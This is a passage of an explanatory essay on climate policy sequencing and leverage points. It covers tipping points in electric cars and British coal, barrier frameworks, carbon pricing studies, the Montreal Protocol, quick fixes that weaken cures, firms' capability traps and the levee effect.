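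The first step Sharpe and Lenton describe took place in Norway, where taxes made electric cars cheaper for buyers. By 2021 more than half of new cars there were electric, over ten times the share in almost any other country. Abolishing the taxes could have reversed this. The second step comes when unsubsidised electric cars cost no more than petrol cars, which would change the market everywhere and be hard to undo. Sharpe and Lenton argued that a few large markets could bring this forward by tightening their standards together, since the European Union, China and California accounted for about half of all car purchases in the ten countries that buy most of the world's cars. Cheaper batteries might then help to electrify trucks and store wind and solar power.

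There is now some evidence of spread between countries. The IEA (2026) showed in a webinar that imports from China had brought the average price of battery cars in Mexico level with that of conventional ones. This supports the later part of the cascade more than the earlier part. Norway has fewer than six million people, so its purchases alone can't have lowered world battery costs much, and most of the fall came from Chinese output.

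Their second example, coal power in Britain, doesn't depend on a learning curve. The government taxed carbon at £9 a tonne from 2013 and £18 from 2015, on top of the price that power companies already paid under the European Union's trading scheme. From late 2015 to 2018, the combined price made gas cheaper to burn than coal. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, so coal plants ran for fewer hours and began to lose money. Their owners closed and demolished them. Even if a later fall in the carbon price had made coal cheaper than gas again, the plants would still have been gone.

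British coal use fell by about 75 percent in roughly five years. The tax caused only part of this fall, because renewables and air quality rules had already weakened the industry. The case still helps show why the duration of a high carbon price matters. Across the European Union as a whole, the price passed the switching level for only a few months in 2017, and few owners would demolish a power station over so short a period.

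Critics also object to the term "tipping point" itself. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that researchers now apply the term to things as different as ocean currents and food waste. They say it suggests a single threshold where there are usually many causes, and that people can judge whether a social change is irreversible only in hindsight. Whether a tipping point is "positive" also depends on who is speaking. In 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, used the same language to warn against pressure on fossil fuels.

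Kopp and colleagues suggest that "leverage point", in Meadows' sense, may be a clearer term for the social cases. It implies that a small change can have a large effect, but not that the effect is self-sustaining or permanent. Their objection about hindsight is hard to answer for electric cars, because nobody will know whether the change lasts until more governments have withdrawn their support. The objection is weaker for British coal, because people can already see that plants have been demolished.

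### What a lower price leaves in place

Price is only one obstacle to a new technology. In simulations by Mercure and colleagues, taxes and subsidies achieved little by themselves because too few electric models were on sale. Requiring manufacturers to sell more of them also achieved little, because buyers still found them too expensive. Combining the two approaches worked much better. Japan's government subsidises electric cars, but they made up less than 3 percent of sales there in 2025. Japanese manufacturers have long concentrated on hybrids, and many people live in apartments with nowhere to charge a car.

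Rules can hold back a technology that is already cheap. By 2021 solar and wind power could generate electricity for less than fossil fuels, yet Sharpe and Lenton found that inadequate grids, the design of electricity markets, expensive finance and vested interests were slowing their growth. Offshore wind boomed in Britain in the early 2000s but stagnated in the Netherlands, although the two countries had started from similar positions. One explanation, which Krueger and colleagues report, is that Britain's Crown Estate, which manages the seabed, actively organised the new industry, while the Dutch tried to fit it into their existing rules.

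Goals can also stay the same when technology changes. Manufacturers used part of what they saved on batteries to lower prices and part to fit larger batteries, so the industry kept offering more car for the money. An electric car also needs as much road and parking space as a petrol car, so a country could electrify every vehicle and still plan its cities around driving.

In Meadows' terms, the learning curve is a reinforcing feedback, so a subsidy that starts it has led from one shallow leverage point to another. Stricter rules may follow. In November 2020, as the technology improved, Britain brought its ban on new petrol and diesel cars forward from 2040 to 2030. But in 2025, after years of falling battery costs, the United States abolished its fuel economy fines and the European Commission proposed more flexibility in its targets for 2030 and 2035. Cheap batteries make a strict rule less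 costly to obey, but passing the rule and keeping it in force also takes political support, some of which may come from the new industry.

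## How an early measure builds support and capacity for a stronger one

An early measure can make a strict rule cheaper to obey. It can also build support for the rule and the capacity to enforce it, as in the earlier example of a fertiliser charge. A subsidy for wind power, for instance, gives manufacturers and landowners an income to defend and gives officials experience of the electricity industry.

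Policy sequencing means ordering measures so that early ones remove the obstacles to later, stricter ones. Most research on it concerns carbon pricing, in which emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide through either a tax or an emissions trading scheme, where the government limits the number of permits and companies trade them. Many economists consider carbon pricing the cheapest way to cut emissions, but its costs fall visibly on organised industries while its benefits are spread across the world and future generations. *Step-by-Step*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes the first steps as in some ways the hardest, because climate policy threatens powerful industries before any strong group has an interest in defending it.

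A measure can be stricter without being deeper. Raising a carbon tax changes only a parameter, whereas replacing national emissions limits with a single European limit changes the system's design, because it moves the power to set the rules. Research on sequencing covers both kinds of change but rarely distinguishes between them.

### Four barriers and the steps that lower them

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues set out the main framework in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018) and, at greater length, in a working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017). They name four barriers to strict climate policy: its cost, the way it distributes gains and losses, weak institutions, and free riding. Free riding occurs when one place pays for emission cuts that benefit everyone, while its industries may move to places with laxer rules.

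In their model, the tightest barrier sets the limit:

strictest feasible policy = min(B₁, B₂, B₃, B₄)

Each B is the strictness that one barrier would allow by itself. Suppose technology costs would allow a carbon price of €20 a tonne, industry's opposition €30, the skills of the responsible agency €50 and foreign competition €60. The highest feasible price is the lowest of these, €20. A subsidy that makes clean technology cheaper might raise the technology limit to €45, but industry's opposition would still limit the carbon price to €30. The government should next compensate or divide its industrial opponents, because training more officials would not yet raise the feasible price.

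Pahle and colleagues illustrate the barriers with Germany and California, which they considered two of the world's most advanced places in climate policy.

| Barrier | Early step that lowers it | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Support new technology, then move to more cost-effective policies | Fixed prices for renewable power, later replaced by auctions | Emission standards for cars, followed by an economy-wide trading scheme |
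| Distribution | Create groups that gain, and exempt or compensate those that lose | Income for new manufacturers and investors, with relief for heavy industry | Business for renewable energy firms and eventually for utilities |
| Institutions | Build on experienced agencies and avoid decisions that opponents can veto | An environment ministry with experience of an earlier renewables law | An air quality agency with decades of technical experience |
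| Free riding | Make agreements with other places and spread technology to them | Joint targets within the European Union | A trading scheme linked to Quebec's, and car standards that other states may adopt |

In 2000, Germany guaranteed fixed prices to producers of renewable electricity, funded by a surcharge on consumers' bills. Solar power then needed about €500 per megawatt-hour. The law was designed to favour new companies because the large utilities were reluctant to change their business. The environment ministry could design the law because its staff had worked with a simpler one since 1991. The economics ministry, which tended to side with established energy companies, remained an obstacle until 2002, when the environment minister won control of renewable energy policy.

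The law's success then made cost an obstacle again. So many people installed solar panels that the surcharge rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, and the public complained. The government moved towards auctions, in which support goes to the producers who ask for the least. By 2016, it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. Meanwhile, Germany raised its 2020 target for the share of renewables in electricity from 20 to 30 percent, and later added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

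In California, the clearest effect of the early measures was to protect a policy from repeal. In 2010, opponents put forward a ballot proposition that would in effect have repealed the state's system for regulating greenhouse gases. Earlier policies had shaped the business of renewable energy companies and utilities, which helped defeat the proposition.

Pahle and colleagues set a demanding test for claims of sequencing. A researcher has to show that a barrier existed, explain how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and establish that a stricter policy followed as a result. Their own two cases, which they present as a source of hypotheses, only partly meet this test. Germany's targets rose as solar panels became cheaper, but the world market, not German policy, came to drive most of the fall in cost. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) argues that the right sequence depends on each country's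 growth model and economic structure, so an order that worked in these cases may fail elsewhere.

### What the order of adoption can show

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied more countries in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, which covers the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, including regulation, subsidies, research and carbon pricing, and six sectors, one of them for general policies, giving 48 possible combinations. A longer working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), gives the details of the study.

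Fifteen of the countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. The researchers worked out which policy type in each pair these countries tended to adopt first, then combined the pairs into a full sequence. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries. The average gap between a country's other measures and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU members to about 18 in Canada.

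Sequencing predicts this order, but it could also appear if the early measures had no effect, because the sequences come only from countries that adopted a carbon price. If 100 countries start with subsidies and 15 later adopt a carbon price, a researcher who studies only those 15 will find that subsidies came first every time and miss the 85 that never adopted a carbon price. To know whether the subsidies helped, the researcher also needs countries that never had them. If 15 percent of those adopted a carbon price too, the subsidies made no difference. If 30 percent did, the subsidies may have made adoption less likely.

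Linsenmeier and colleagues also had to drop several pioneers from their sample, including Finland, Sweden and Norway, because the records of their other policies were incomplete. These countries introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before many of the usual early steps were common anywhere, so they are the most likely exceptions to the pattern. The 15 adopters in the sample made fewer than 15 separate decisions, because Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got their carbon price through one European law in 2003.

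Linsenmeier and colleagues compared each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not adopted one by that year, and repeated the matching 1,000 times. On average, adopters had already used about 11 more of the 48 combinations. Because randomly matched countries can differ in other ways, the researchers also accounted for characteristics such as income, education and fossil fuel reserves, which made the association smaller and less certain. Adopters with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result depended more on individual countries.

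Causation could also run the other way. A government that intends to adopt a carbon price may introduce subsidies first to prepare for it. The sequence would then be deliberate, but it wouldn't show that the preparation was necessary. Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also note that some of the largest emitters without a carbon price had by then used as wide a range of policies as the adopters had. Those countries may be about to adopt a carbon price, or they may show that using a wide range of other policies doesn't always lead to one.

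Countries may also accumulate long lists of policies by imitating each other. Savin, Mundt and Bellanca found in *The paradox of climate policy diffusion* that peer pressure among G20 countries makes them more alike in the number of new climate policies they adopt but less alike in how strict those policies are. A government can therefore add measures because its peers have them, without building any support for stricter ones. Counting policies, as the study of carbon pricing did, may overstate a country's progress.

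Newer studies measure more than the number of policies. In *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues analysed 3,917 policy instruments in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022. Countries that specialised in particular instruments and sectors cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output faster. The effect was stronger where governments had long-term targets and dedicated bodies such as climate ministries. This supports the idea that administrative capacity matters, but does not necessarily show that early measures created it.

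*Which drives what?*, by Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, examines the direction of influence among targets, carbon prices and emission cuts. It uses Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another. The test can distinguish countries where prices rose before emissions fell from countries where emissions fell first, but it can't rule out a common cause. For example, if a green party enters government and raises the target in its first year and the carbon price in its third, the target will predict the price without having caused it.

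Early subsidies may also fail to reduce the penalties on fossil fuels that are needed later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the United States to compare starting with subsidies to starting with penalties. When both strategies reached the same long-term reduction in emissions, the subsidy-first strategy still needed later penalties of similar size. Its advantage would therefore have to be political, with the subsidies making people more willing to accept those penalties.

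### A scheme that grew stricter and subsidies that caused a backlash

Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) compared two European Union policies in *Starting low, reaching high?* to see how an early measure affects a later one. The policies were the emissions trading scheme and the Renewable Energy Directive, which sets targets that member states have met largely through their own subsidies. The researchers interviewed 19 experts, most of them officials, and used process tracing, which reconstructs the steps between a cause and its outcome from documents and testimony.

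The trading scheme began in 2005 with generous limits, and companies received almost all their permits free. Permits were cheap, which undercut warnings that the scheme would ruin industry and gave reformers an argument for tightening it. The free permits also led companies to put less effort into fighting the scheme itself. One interviewee recalled that industry representatives asked only for more permits. Governments also had to collect emissions data from individual companies, and a community of experts formed who wanted the scheme to work.

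At first, each government set its own national limit and had a reason to favour its own industry. Negotiating these limits was so frustrating that member states accepted a single European limit in the 2009 reform, although they usually resist giving up such powers. This was the deepest change in the sequence, and it came from experience with a poorly designed first version. The European limit initially fell by 1.74 percent a year. A 2018 reform increased the rate to 2.2 percent from 2021, after which permit prices rose to between €20 and €30. Outside pressure also contributed, since the EU's international commitments fed almost directly into the limit.

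The EU is again starting cautiously. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, a second trading scheme for transport and heating will begin in 2028, with its price initially capped at €45 a tonne to protect poorer households.

The renewables subsidies helped make the technology cheaper, but several governments failed to lower their payments as costs fell. Investors made very large profits, and consumers or public budgets paid for them. Problems began in Spain in about 2007 and followed in the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria. Governments sharply cut the subsidies, in some cases even for installations already running, and many people in the industry lost their jobs. Seven interviewees said the experience had made member states less willing to support stricter European targets. The EU later raised its overall target but gave up binding targets for individual countries.

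The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver called this kind of process self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects weaken its support (*When Policies Undo Themselves*, 2015). Organised groups may suffer losses they did not foresee, and voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Experience with a policy can also draw attention to alternatives. Energy-intensive companies got no exemption from the rising cost of the Czech subsidies and lobbied hard against them. Germany exempted such companies, and its subsidies survived, though other consumers had to pay more.

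The comparison also weakens one prediction of sequencing theory, that companies which benefit from subsidies will later campaign for a carbon price. For many years they did not. Supporters of renewables feared that emissions trading would replace their subsidies, while supporters of trading argued that more wind power freed permits for others to use and so left total emissions unchanged. More recently the two groups have cooperated, but Leipprand and colleagues attribute the move towards carbon pricing more to cheaper renewables and to officials' learning than to a coalition. Of the 19 interviewees, 11 were German, so the evidence leans towards one country's view. The two policies also developed together under the same institutions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either policy's design.

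### Whether voters accept the next step

Voters can stop a stricter measure even when officials and industries are ready for it. In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a tougher climate law, although many already had access to subsidies for renewable energy or tax reductions for electric cars. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed 1,511 voters around the time of the vote. Each person saw four pairs of invented policy packages, with randomly chosen taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights, and rated each package from 1 (full opposition) to 5 (full support). They were also asked how far existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them.

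People who reported no influence gave packages without a petrol tax an average rating of 3.04, and packages with the highest tax, 0.56 francs a litre, an average of 2.66. Among people who reported an influence, the average fell only slightly, from 3.16 to 3.09.

People's experience of earlier policies, unlike the tax levels, was not randomly assigned. Someone who worries about the climate may be more likely both to use a subsidy and to accept a tax. Montfort and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the difference was largest among right-wing voters. At the far right, people who reported a strong influence from earlier policies gave average ratings of 3.6 to 3.7, while those who reported none gave 2 to 2.3. If shared environmental values explained the result, the researchers argue, the difference should have been largest on the left. But right-wing voters who say that climate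 policies changed their behaviour may be unusual in having already cared about the climate. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

Montfort and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports, the density of electric car charging stations in each municipality. It had no clear relation to support for carbon taxes in general. For petrol taxes alone, as the tax rose from zero to its maximum, the average rating fell from 3.16 to 2.86 in places without stations, but only from 2.94 to 2.89 in places with about 2.6 stations per square kilometre. The two ratings are almost identical at the highest tax, and the places differed mainly in how people rated packages with no petrol tax. Montfort and colleagues take the smaller fall as a sign that charging stations make the tax more acceptable, but it offers little reason to expect that more stations would help a high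 petrol tax win a vote.

After the defeat, the Swiss government returned to subsidies, and 59.1 percent of voters approved a law based on them in 2023.

An experiment in Germany suggests how much support a government loses when it proposes a stricter climate policy. Goerg, Pondorfer and Stöhr (2023), in *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, surveyed 15,000 people in 2021. About half read about a mix of EU measures to cut emissions by 40 percent by 2030, then about a mix to cut them by 55 percent, and support fell from 70 to 59 percent. The others read about a carbon price that would stay at €55 a tonne, then about one that would rise to €80, €105 or €130, and support fell from 46 to 29 percent. Support hardly changed in a control group of 206 people who read about the weaker policy twice.

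The experiment doesn't test sequencing, because participants reacted within minutes to news of a stricter policy and had not spent years living with the weaker one and its benefits. It does show that an early measure would need to win over about 17 percent of the public to make the higher carbon price as popular as the lower one had been.

### Starting with a part that can be undone

People may also oppose a reform because they don't know how it will turn out. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland, economists who studied the move from communism to market economies, argued that governments can start a reform more easily if they introduce it in stages, because people lose less by turning back early than they would after adopting everything at once.

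Suppose a package of reforms will bring a country either a gain of 10 or a loss of 12, with equal chances. If the country adopts the whole package and cannot undo it, the expected value is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−12) = −1

so a majority that cares about the average result should reject it. Now suppose the country can begin with one part, which costs nothing in itself and reveals whether the full package will succeed. If the news is good, the country completes the reform and gains 10. If it's bad, the country reverses the first part at a cost of 2. The expected value of starting is

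½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = +4

The improvement depends on people learning something from the first part. If they learn nothing, they then face the original gamble, which has an expected value of −1. Reversal must also involve only a small loss. If the loss is 10, the expected value of starting falls to zero.

Dewatripont and Roland added that the order of a reform's parts affects whether a country continues with it. If a popular part comes first, the people who gain from it may accept the next part to protect those gains. If the parts work badly on their own, stopping halfway is unattractive, so the country has reason to either finish the reform or reverse it.

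But easy reversal makes a successful reform vulnerable. Suppose there is a probability p that a hostile government will undo the reform even though it works, again at a loss of 2. The expected value of starting becomes 4 − 6p. The country could protect the reform by raising the loss from reversal to, say, 8, so that no hostile government would attempt it. The expected value would then be ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = +1, because the country would also lose more when correcting a real mistake. In this example, protection is worthwhile only if a hostile reversal is more likely than not.

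Carbon prices are at risk of being withdrawn. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and Canada ended its consumer fuel charge in 2025, after six years.

Reformers can reduce the conflict between flexibility and durability by keeping a measure easy to correct while officials are learning and making it harder to repeal later. In California, state agencies introduced several climate measures as regulations, which a later administration could have changed fairly easily. The legislature then wrote some of them into law, including limits on new long-term contracts for power from high-emission plants. Emissions permits protect a policy in another way, because their owners will resist losing something valuable, though they may also resist later improvements.

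### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most complete example of a weak first step that governments later tightened. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, were damaging the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The original treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten more years. Even with full compliance, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising.

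In London in 1990, governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to 1996 and added other chemicals to the agreement. Developing countries agreed to stop using CFCs by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol lowered all four barriers that Pahle and colleagues describe. It created a future market for CFC substitutes, which gave chemical companies a reason to develop them, and the substitutes became cheaper. Many companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements, so they had less to lose from a ban. The treaty required regular scientific and technical assessments, and engineers from the affected industries helped judge which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. It also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which made free riding less attractive,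 and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

Governments might have tightened the treaty anyway, because the science changed rapidly. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but scientists did not confirm that chlorine was causing it until around the time the treaty was signed. In March 1988, an international panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Some of the support that seems to come from the first step may therefore have come from these discoveries. The two influences can't be separated by comparing cases, because there was only one such treaty.

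Ozone depletion was also easier to address than many other problems. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the chemicals were a minor expense for most of their customers. People could keep using refrigerators and hardly notice that the chemicals inside had changed. By contrast, a coal company can't easily switch to making solar panels, and almost every part of an economy uses fossil fuels. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs under the ozone treaty turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to cut them until 2016.

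The Montreal Protocol had unusually strong rules for changing its own terms from the start. A two-thirds majority of governments could tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the new limits then bound every member without another round of ratification. In practice governments decided by consensus, but no country could hold up a change by failing to ratify it. The limits set in 1987 were weak, so the treaty is better evidence for starting with modest limits and a good procedure for tightening them than for starting with modest limits alone.

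## How relieving a symptom can weaken the drive for a cure

The Montreal Protocol's first limits were weak, but they did not hide the damage to the ozone layer, which scientists kept measuring and governments kept hearing about. Other early measures make a problem less noticeable while its cause continues, so people have less reason to deal with the cause. This is one way absorption can occur.

People can respond to the symptom of a problem with a quick fix, which reduces it at once, or with a cure, which reduces it more but takes longer to work. The symptom prompts both responses, so once the fix has eased it, people put less effort into the cure. Specialists in system dynamics, the kind of computer modelling Meadows practised, call this pattern "shifting the burden". The management scholar Peter Senge described it in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), and in his version the fix also has a side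 effect that weakens the cure.

### A model of a hidden problem

Suppose a city has 100 faulty water pipes that let in bacteria and make the water taste bad. Five more pipes fail each year. The city relies on complaints to find the faults, and each year it repairs 20 percent of those that residents notice. If P is the number of faulty pipes and h is the share of faults that nobody notices, then

change in P per year = 5 − 0.2 × (1 − h) × P

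At first residents notice every fault, so h is 0. The city repairs 20 pipes in the first year, and P falls to 85. Fewer faults mean fewer complaints and fewer repairs, until P settles at 25, where the city repairs five pipes a year and five more fail.

Now suppose the city hands out filters that remove the bad taste in 60 percent of cases, so h is 0.6. Residents notice only 40 of the 100 faults, the city repairs eight pipes in the first year, and P falls only to 97.

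| Year | Faulty pipes without filters (all noticed) | Faulty pipes with filters | Faults noticed with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 87 | 35 |
| 10 | 33 | 79 | 32 |
| 20 | 26 | 70 | 28 |
| Long run | 25 | 62.5 | 25 |

With the filters, residents notice fewer faults for the first 11 years than they would without them. In the long run they notice 25 either way, so nobody who relies on complaints can tell that the city with filters has two and a half times as many faulty pipes. If the filters then stopped working, the number of noticed faults would jump from 25 to 62.5.

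The filters leave the long-run number of faulty pipes unchanged only if they also make repairs more effective. For P to settle at 25, the repair rate r has to satisfy r × (1 − h) = 0.2, so

r = 0.2 / (1 − h)

With h at 0.6, r has to be 0.5, or 2.5 times the original rate. In general, a fix that hides a share h of the problem has to make work on the cure 1/(1 − h) times as effective. A fix that hides 90 percent would have to make it ten times as effective. Filters could do this if, for example, the people who install them also test the water and tell the city which pipes to repair.

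A fix that fails this condition may still be worth having if it prevents harm as well as hiding it. If the filters remove the bacteria along with the taste, bad water reaches people from 25 pipes in the long run, the same as without filters, but total harm over the first 20 years is about a quarter lower than without them. If the filters hide 60 percent of the faults but make the water safe in only 30 percent of cases, the long-run harm is equivalent to bad water from about 44 pipes, and the city would have been better off without filters.

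### Lost pressure and lost capacity

The city in this example could still repair its pipes as well as before, but it has lost the pressure to repair them, which would return as soon as the filters were gone. A fix can also destroy the capacity to carry out a cure. In Jimma, for example, herbicides and official household groups partly destroyed shared labour.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* illustrates lost capacity with an insurance company's branch office. The branch receives a claim too complex for its staff, so head office sends a team of experts. This works well, and the branch asks for the team again. Its own staff never learn to handle difficult claims, the most talented leave for places where they can, and the branch needs the experts more and more often.

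In the model, lost capacity lowers the repair rate. Suppose the city responds to the drop in complaints by dismissing half its repair crews, so that it repairs only 10 percent of the noticed faults each year. The number of faulty pipes then rises from 100 to 125, and residents notice 50 of them. If the city removed the filters, the total would fall only to 50 until it had hired and trained new crews. With all its crews at work, the long-run total would be 25. Lost capacity therefore lasts longer than lost pressure, but it's easier to detect because the visible problem gets worse.

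In *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*, Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson (1995) turned Senge's description into a computer model and ran it with and without the quick fix. With the fix, the symptom fell by about 40 percent and stayed there, while the cure grew at first and then dwindled. Without it, the symptom got worse before falling almost to zero. The simulation confirms that Senge's account is coherent, but its results follow from assumptions the modellers chose, some of which were missing from his diagram. They also built two models of a related pattern, in which a fix has delayed side effects that worsen the original problem. The two models had different structures but behaved in much the same way, so recognising such a pattern in a real organisation doesn't establish what is causing it.

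A weak measure is also easy to mistake for one that absorbs pressure. In *Intervening in the Shallow End*, Mishkin (2026) argues that the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals and 169 targets that United Nations members adopted in 2015, absorb pressure and stabilise the present model of development, because governments and companies can adopt their vocabulary without changing any rules. Of the 139 targets with trend data, 36 percent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent are advancing too slowly, and 15 percent have fallen below their 2015 level. These figures would look the same if the goals were merely too weak to matter. To show that the goals absorb pressure, Mishkin would need evidence that governments or campaigners pushed less hard for new rules on debt, tax or trade because the goals existed. In 2024, United Nations members adopted a Pact for the Future that takes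 up debt and tax rules. Mishkin considers it largely procedural so far, but its adoption suggests that the goals had not ended the demand for deeper change.

### Firms that fight fires

Some of the most detailed evidence of lost capacity comes from industry. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms, from car makers to oil companies, to explain why programmes to improve operations so often fail. When a factory misses its target, its manager can make people work longer or give them time to improve the process, for instance by maintaining machines or tracing the cause of defects. An extra hour of production adds only that hour's output, while an hour of improvement can raise the output of every later hour. But the benefit of improvement takes months to arrive in a simple process and can take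 years in a complicated one, such as product development.

When a factory manager raises the production target, workers with no spare time can meet it only by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises at first because neglected machines keep running for a while. When the machines begin to break down, the factory falls further behind and the manager demands still more production. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

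Managers in the trap often misread its cause. Suppose a target requires six more hours of production from each person every week, and employees find two by taking shorter breaks and four by dropping improvement work. A manager who sees only the output will think the pressure made each person work six more hours, when it actually added two. The manager will also conclude that the staff had been slacking, and will press them harder next time.

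Pressure rises throughout this process, but people respond by producing more instead of removing the cause of the trouble. Keeping a problem painful may therefore delay a cure, because people who are struggling to cope have no time to work on one.

The quick fix also changed the deeper parts of these firms. Companies promoted the people who rescued late projects, and those people tended to promote others like themselves. Managers came to believe that their employees were lazy or undisciplined. These changes reached the firms' design, which includes incentives, and their intent, which includes beliefs. A chain of leverage can therefore run from shallow to deep and still make the system worse.

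Firms can escape the trap, though performance usually drops first. In 1991 the chemical company DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less. A DuPont team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game in which players ran a plant and saw costs rise before they fell. About 1,200 people had played it by the end of 1992.

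| | Plants that adopted the programme | 23 comparable plants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in time between pump failures, per doubling of operating experience | 12 percent | 5 percent |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | Down 20 percent | Up 7 percent |

The comparison group makes this better evidence than a success story alone. But nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so those that adopted it may already have had keener managers.

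An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994, when its owner, BP, was thinking of selling or closing it. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, as managers who had played the game had expected. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off surplus butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but had believed they had no time for such work.

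Even a real cure can reduce the pressure to continue it. A member of the DuPont team predicted that the company would move people to other work as soon as the problems declined, and that the problems would then return. Company-wide cost cuts did later take staff away from the programme and limit its expansion.

### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the small floods that would regularly remind people of the danger, so they may build on land they would otherwise have avoided. A flood high enough to overtop the levee then does more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

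Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, or ten houses a year on average. A levee that holds back all but a once-in-a-century flood cuts the average to one house a year. If the protection encourages building and the number of houses grows to 500, the average rises to five a year. This is still half the original figure, but a single flood now damages 500 houses instead of 100. The average would return to ten a year only if the number of houses grew to 1,000.

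A levee can reduce the usual flood damage but make the worst case worse. UC Davis researchers estimated that levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year. They also found that when levees fail or overflow, the long-term damage can be far worse than if the levees had never been built.

There is good evidence that levees attract building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees in the United States raised the rate of housing development by more than 50 percent compared with unprotected areas. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. Urban growth generally sped up on protected flood plains after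 construction, and it sped up more there than in the surrounding counties. In some counties, however, growth slowed after the levee went up.

Whether a false sense of safety causes the building is less clear. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and of similar effects from other protective measures, such as insurance. About 70 percent reported conclusive evidence of such an effect, and only 5 percent found it absent or mitigated. These shares don't measure how often levees backfire, because researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem. Fusinato and colleagues also warn that more building behind a levee doesn't prove the effect, since the new residents may understand the risk and prepare for it. Yet 43 percent of the studies measured only how many people or buildings were exposed.

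In a global simulation, Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026, *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*) found that levees greatly reduced flooding in the areas they protected, but urban areas there grew faster than elsewhere, and population growth largely cancelled the benefit. Floods now affect about as many people, even with levees, as they did in earlier decades without them. Much of that population growth would have happened anyway, so the levees did not cause all of the lost benefit.

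These findings don't show that the levee effect is inevitable. Ding and colleagues suggest that American laws and regulations gradually reversed the faster growth behind levees. Their evidence is that the pattern changed over time, which other developments could also explain. If they are right, a rule about where people may build, which is a change of design, can preserve most of the levee's benefit.

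### Whether crises lead to reform

The idea of shifting the burden assumes that people would have worked on a cure without the quick fix. The pipe model represents this assumption with the figure 0.2, the share of noticed faults that the city repairs each year. If the city ignored complaints altogether, it would make no repairs for the filters to reduce.

Disasters provide one test of the assumption, because they are painful and hard to hide. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had agreed to an international plan for reducing disaster risk. The countries scored their own progress on 22 activities, and 63 reported an improvement between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. But countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the rest. If anything, they improved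 slightly less. Governments may overstate their own progress, and some reforms take longer than eight years. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that disasters regularly push governments into action.

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) appears to show the opposite. It compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. By the second event, risk management had improved in 71 percent of the pairs and vulnerability had fallen in 80 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that societies learn from extreme events. But they had no comparison areas without a first disaster, and vulnerability to floods and droughts was falling worldwide during those decades. Most of the countries in the other study also improved, whether or not disaster had struck. Some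 of the apparent learning may therefore be progress that was already under way.

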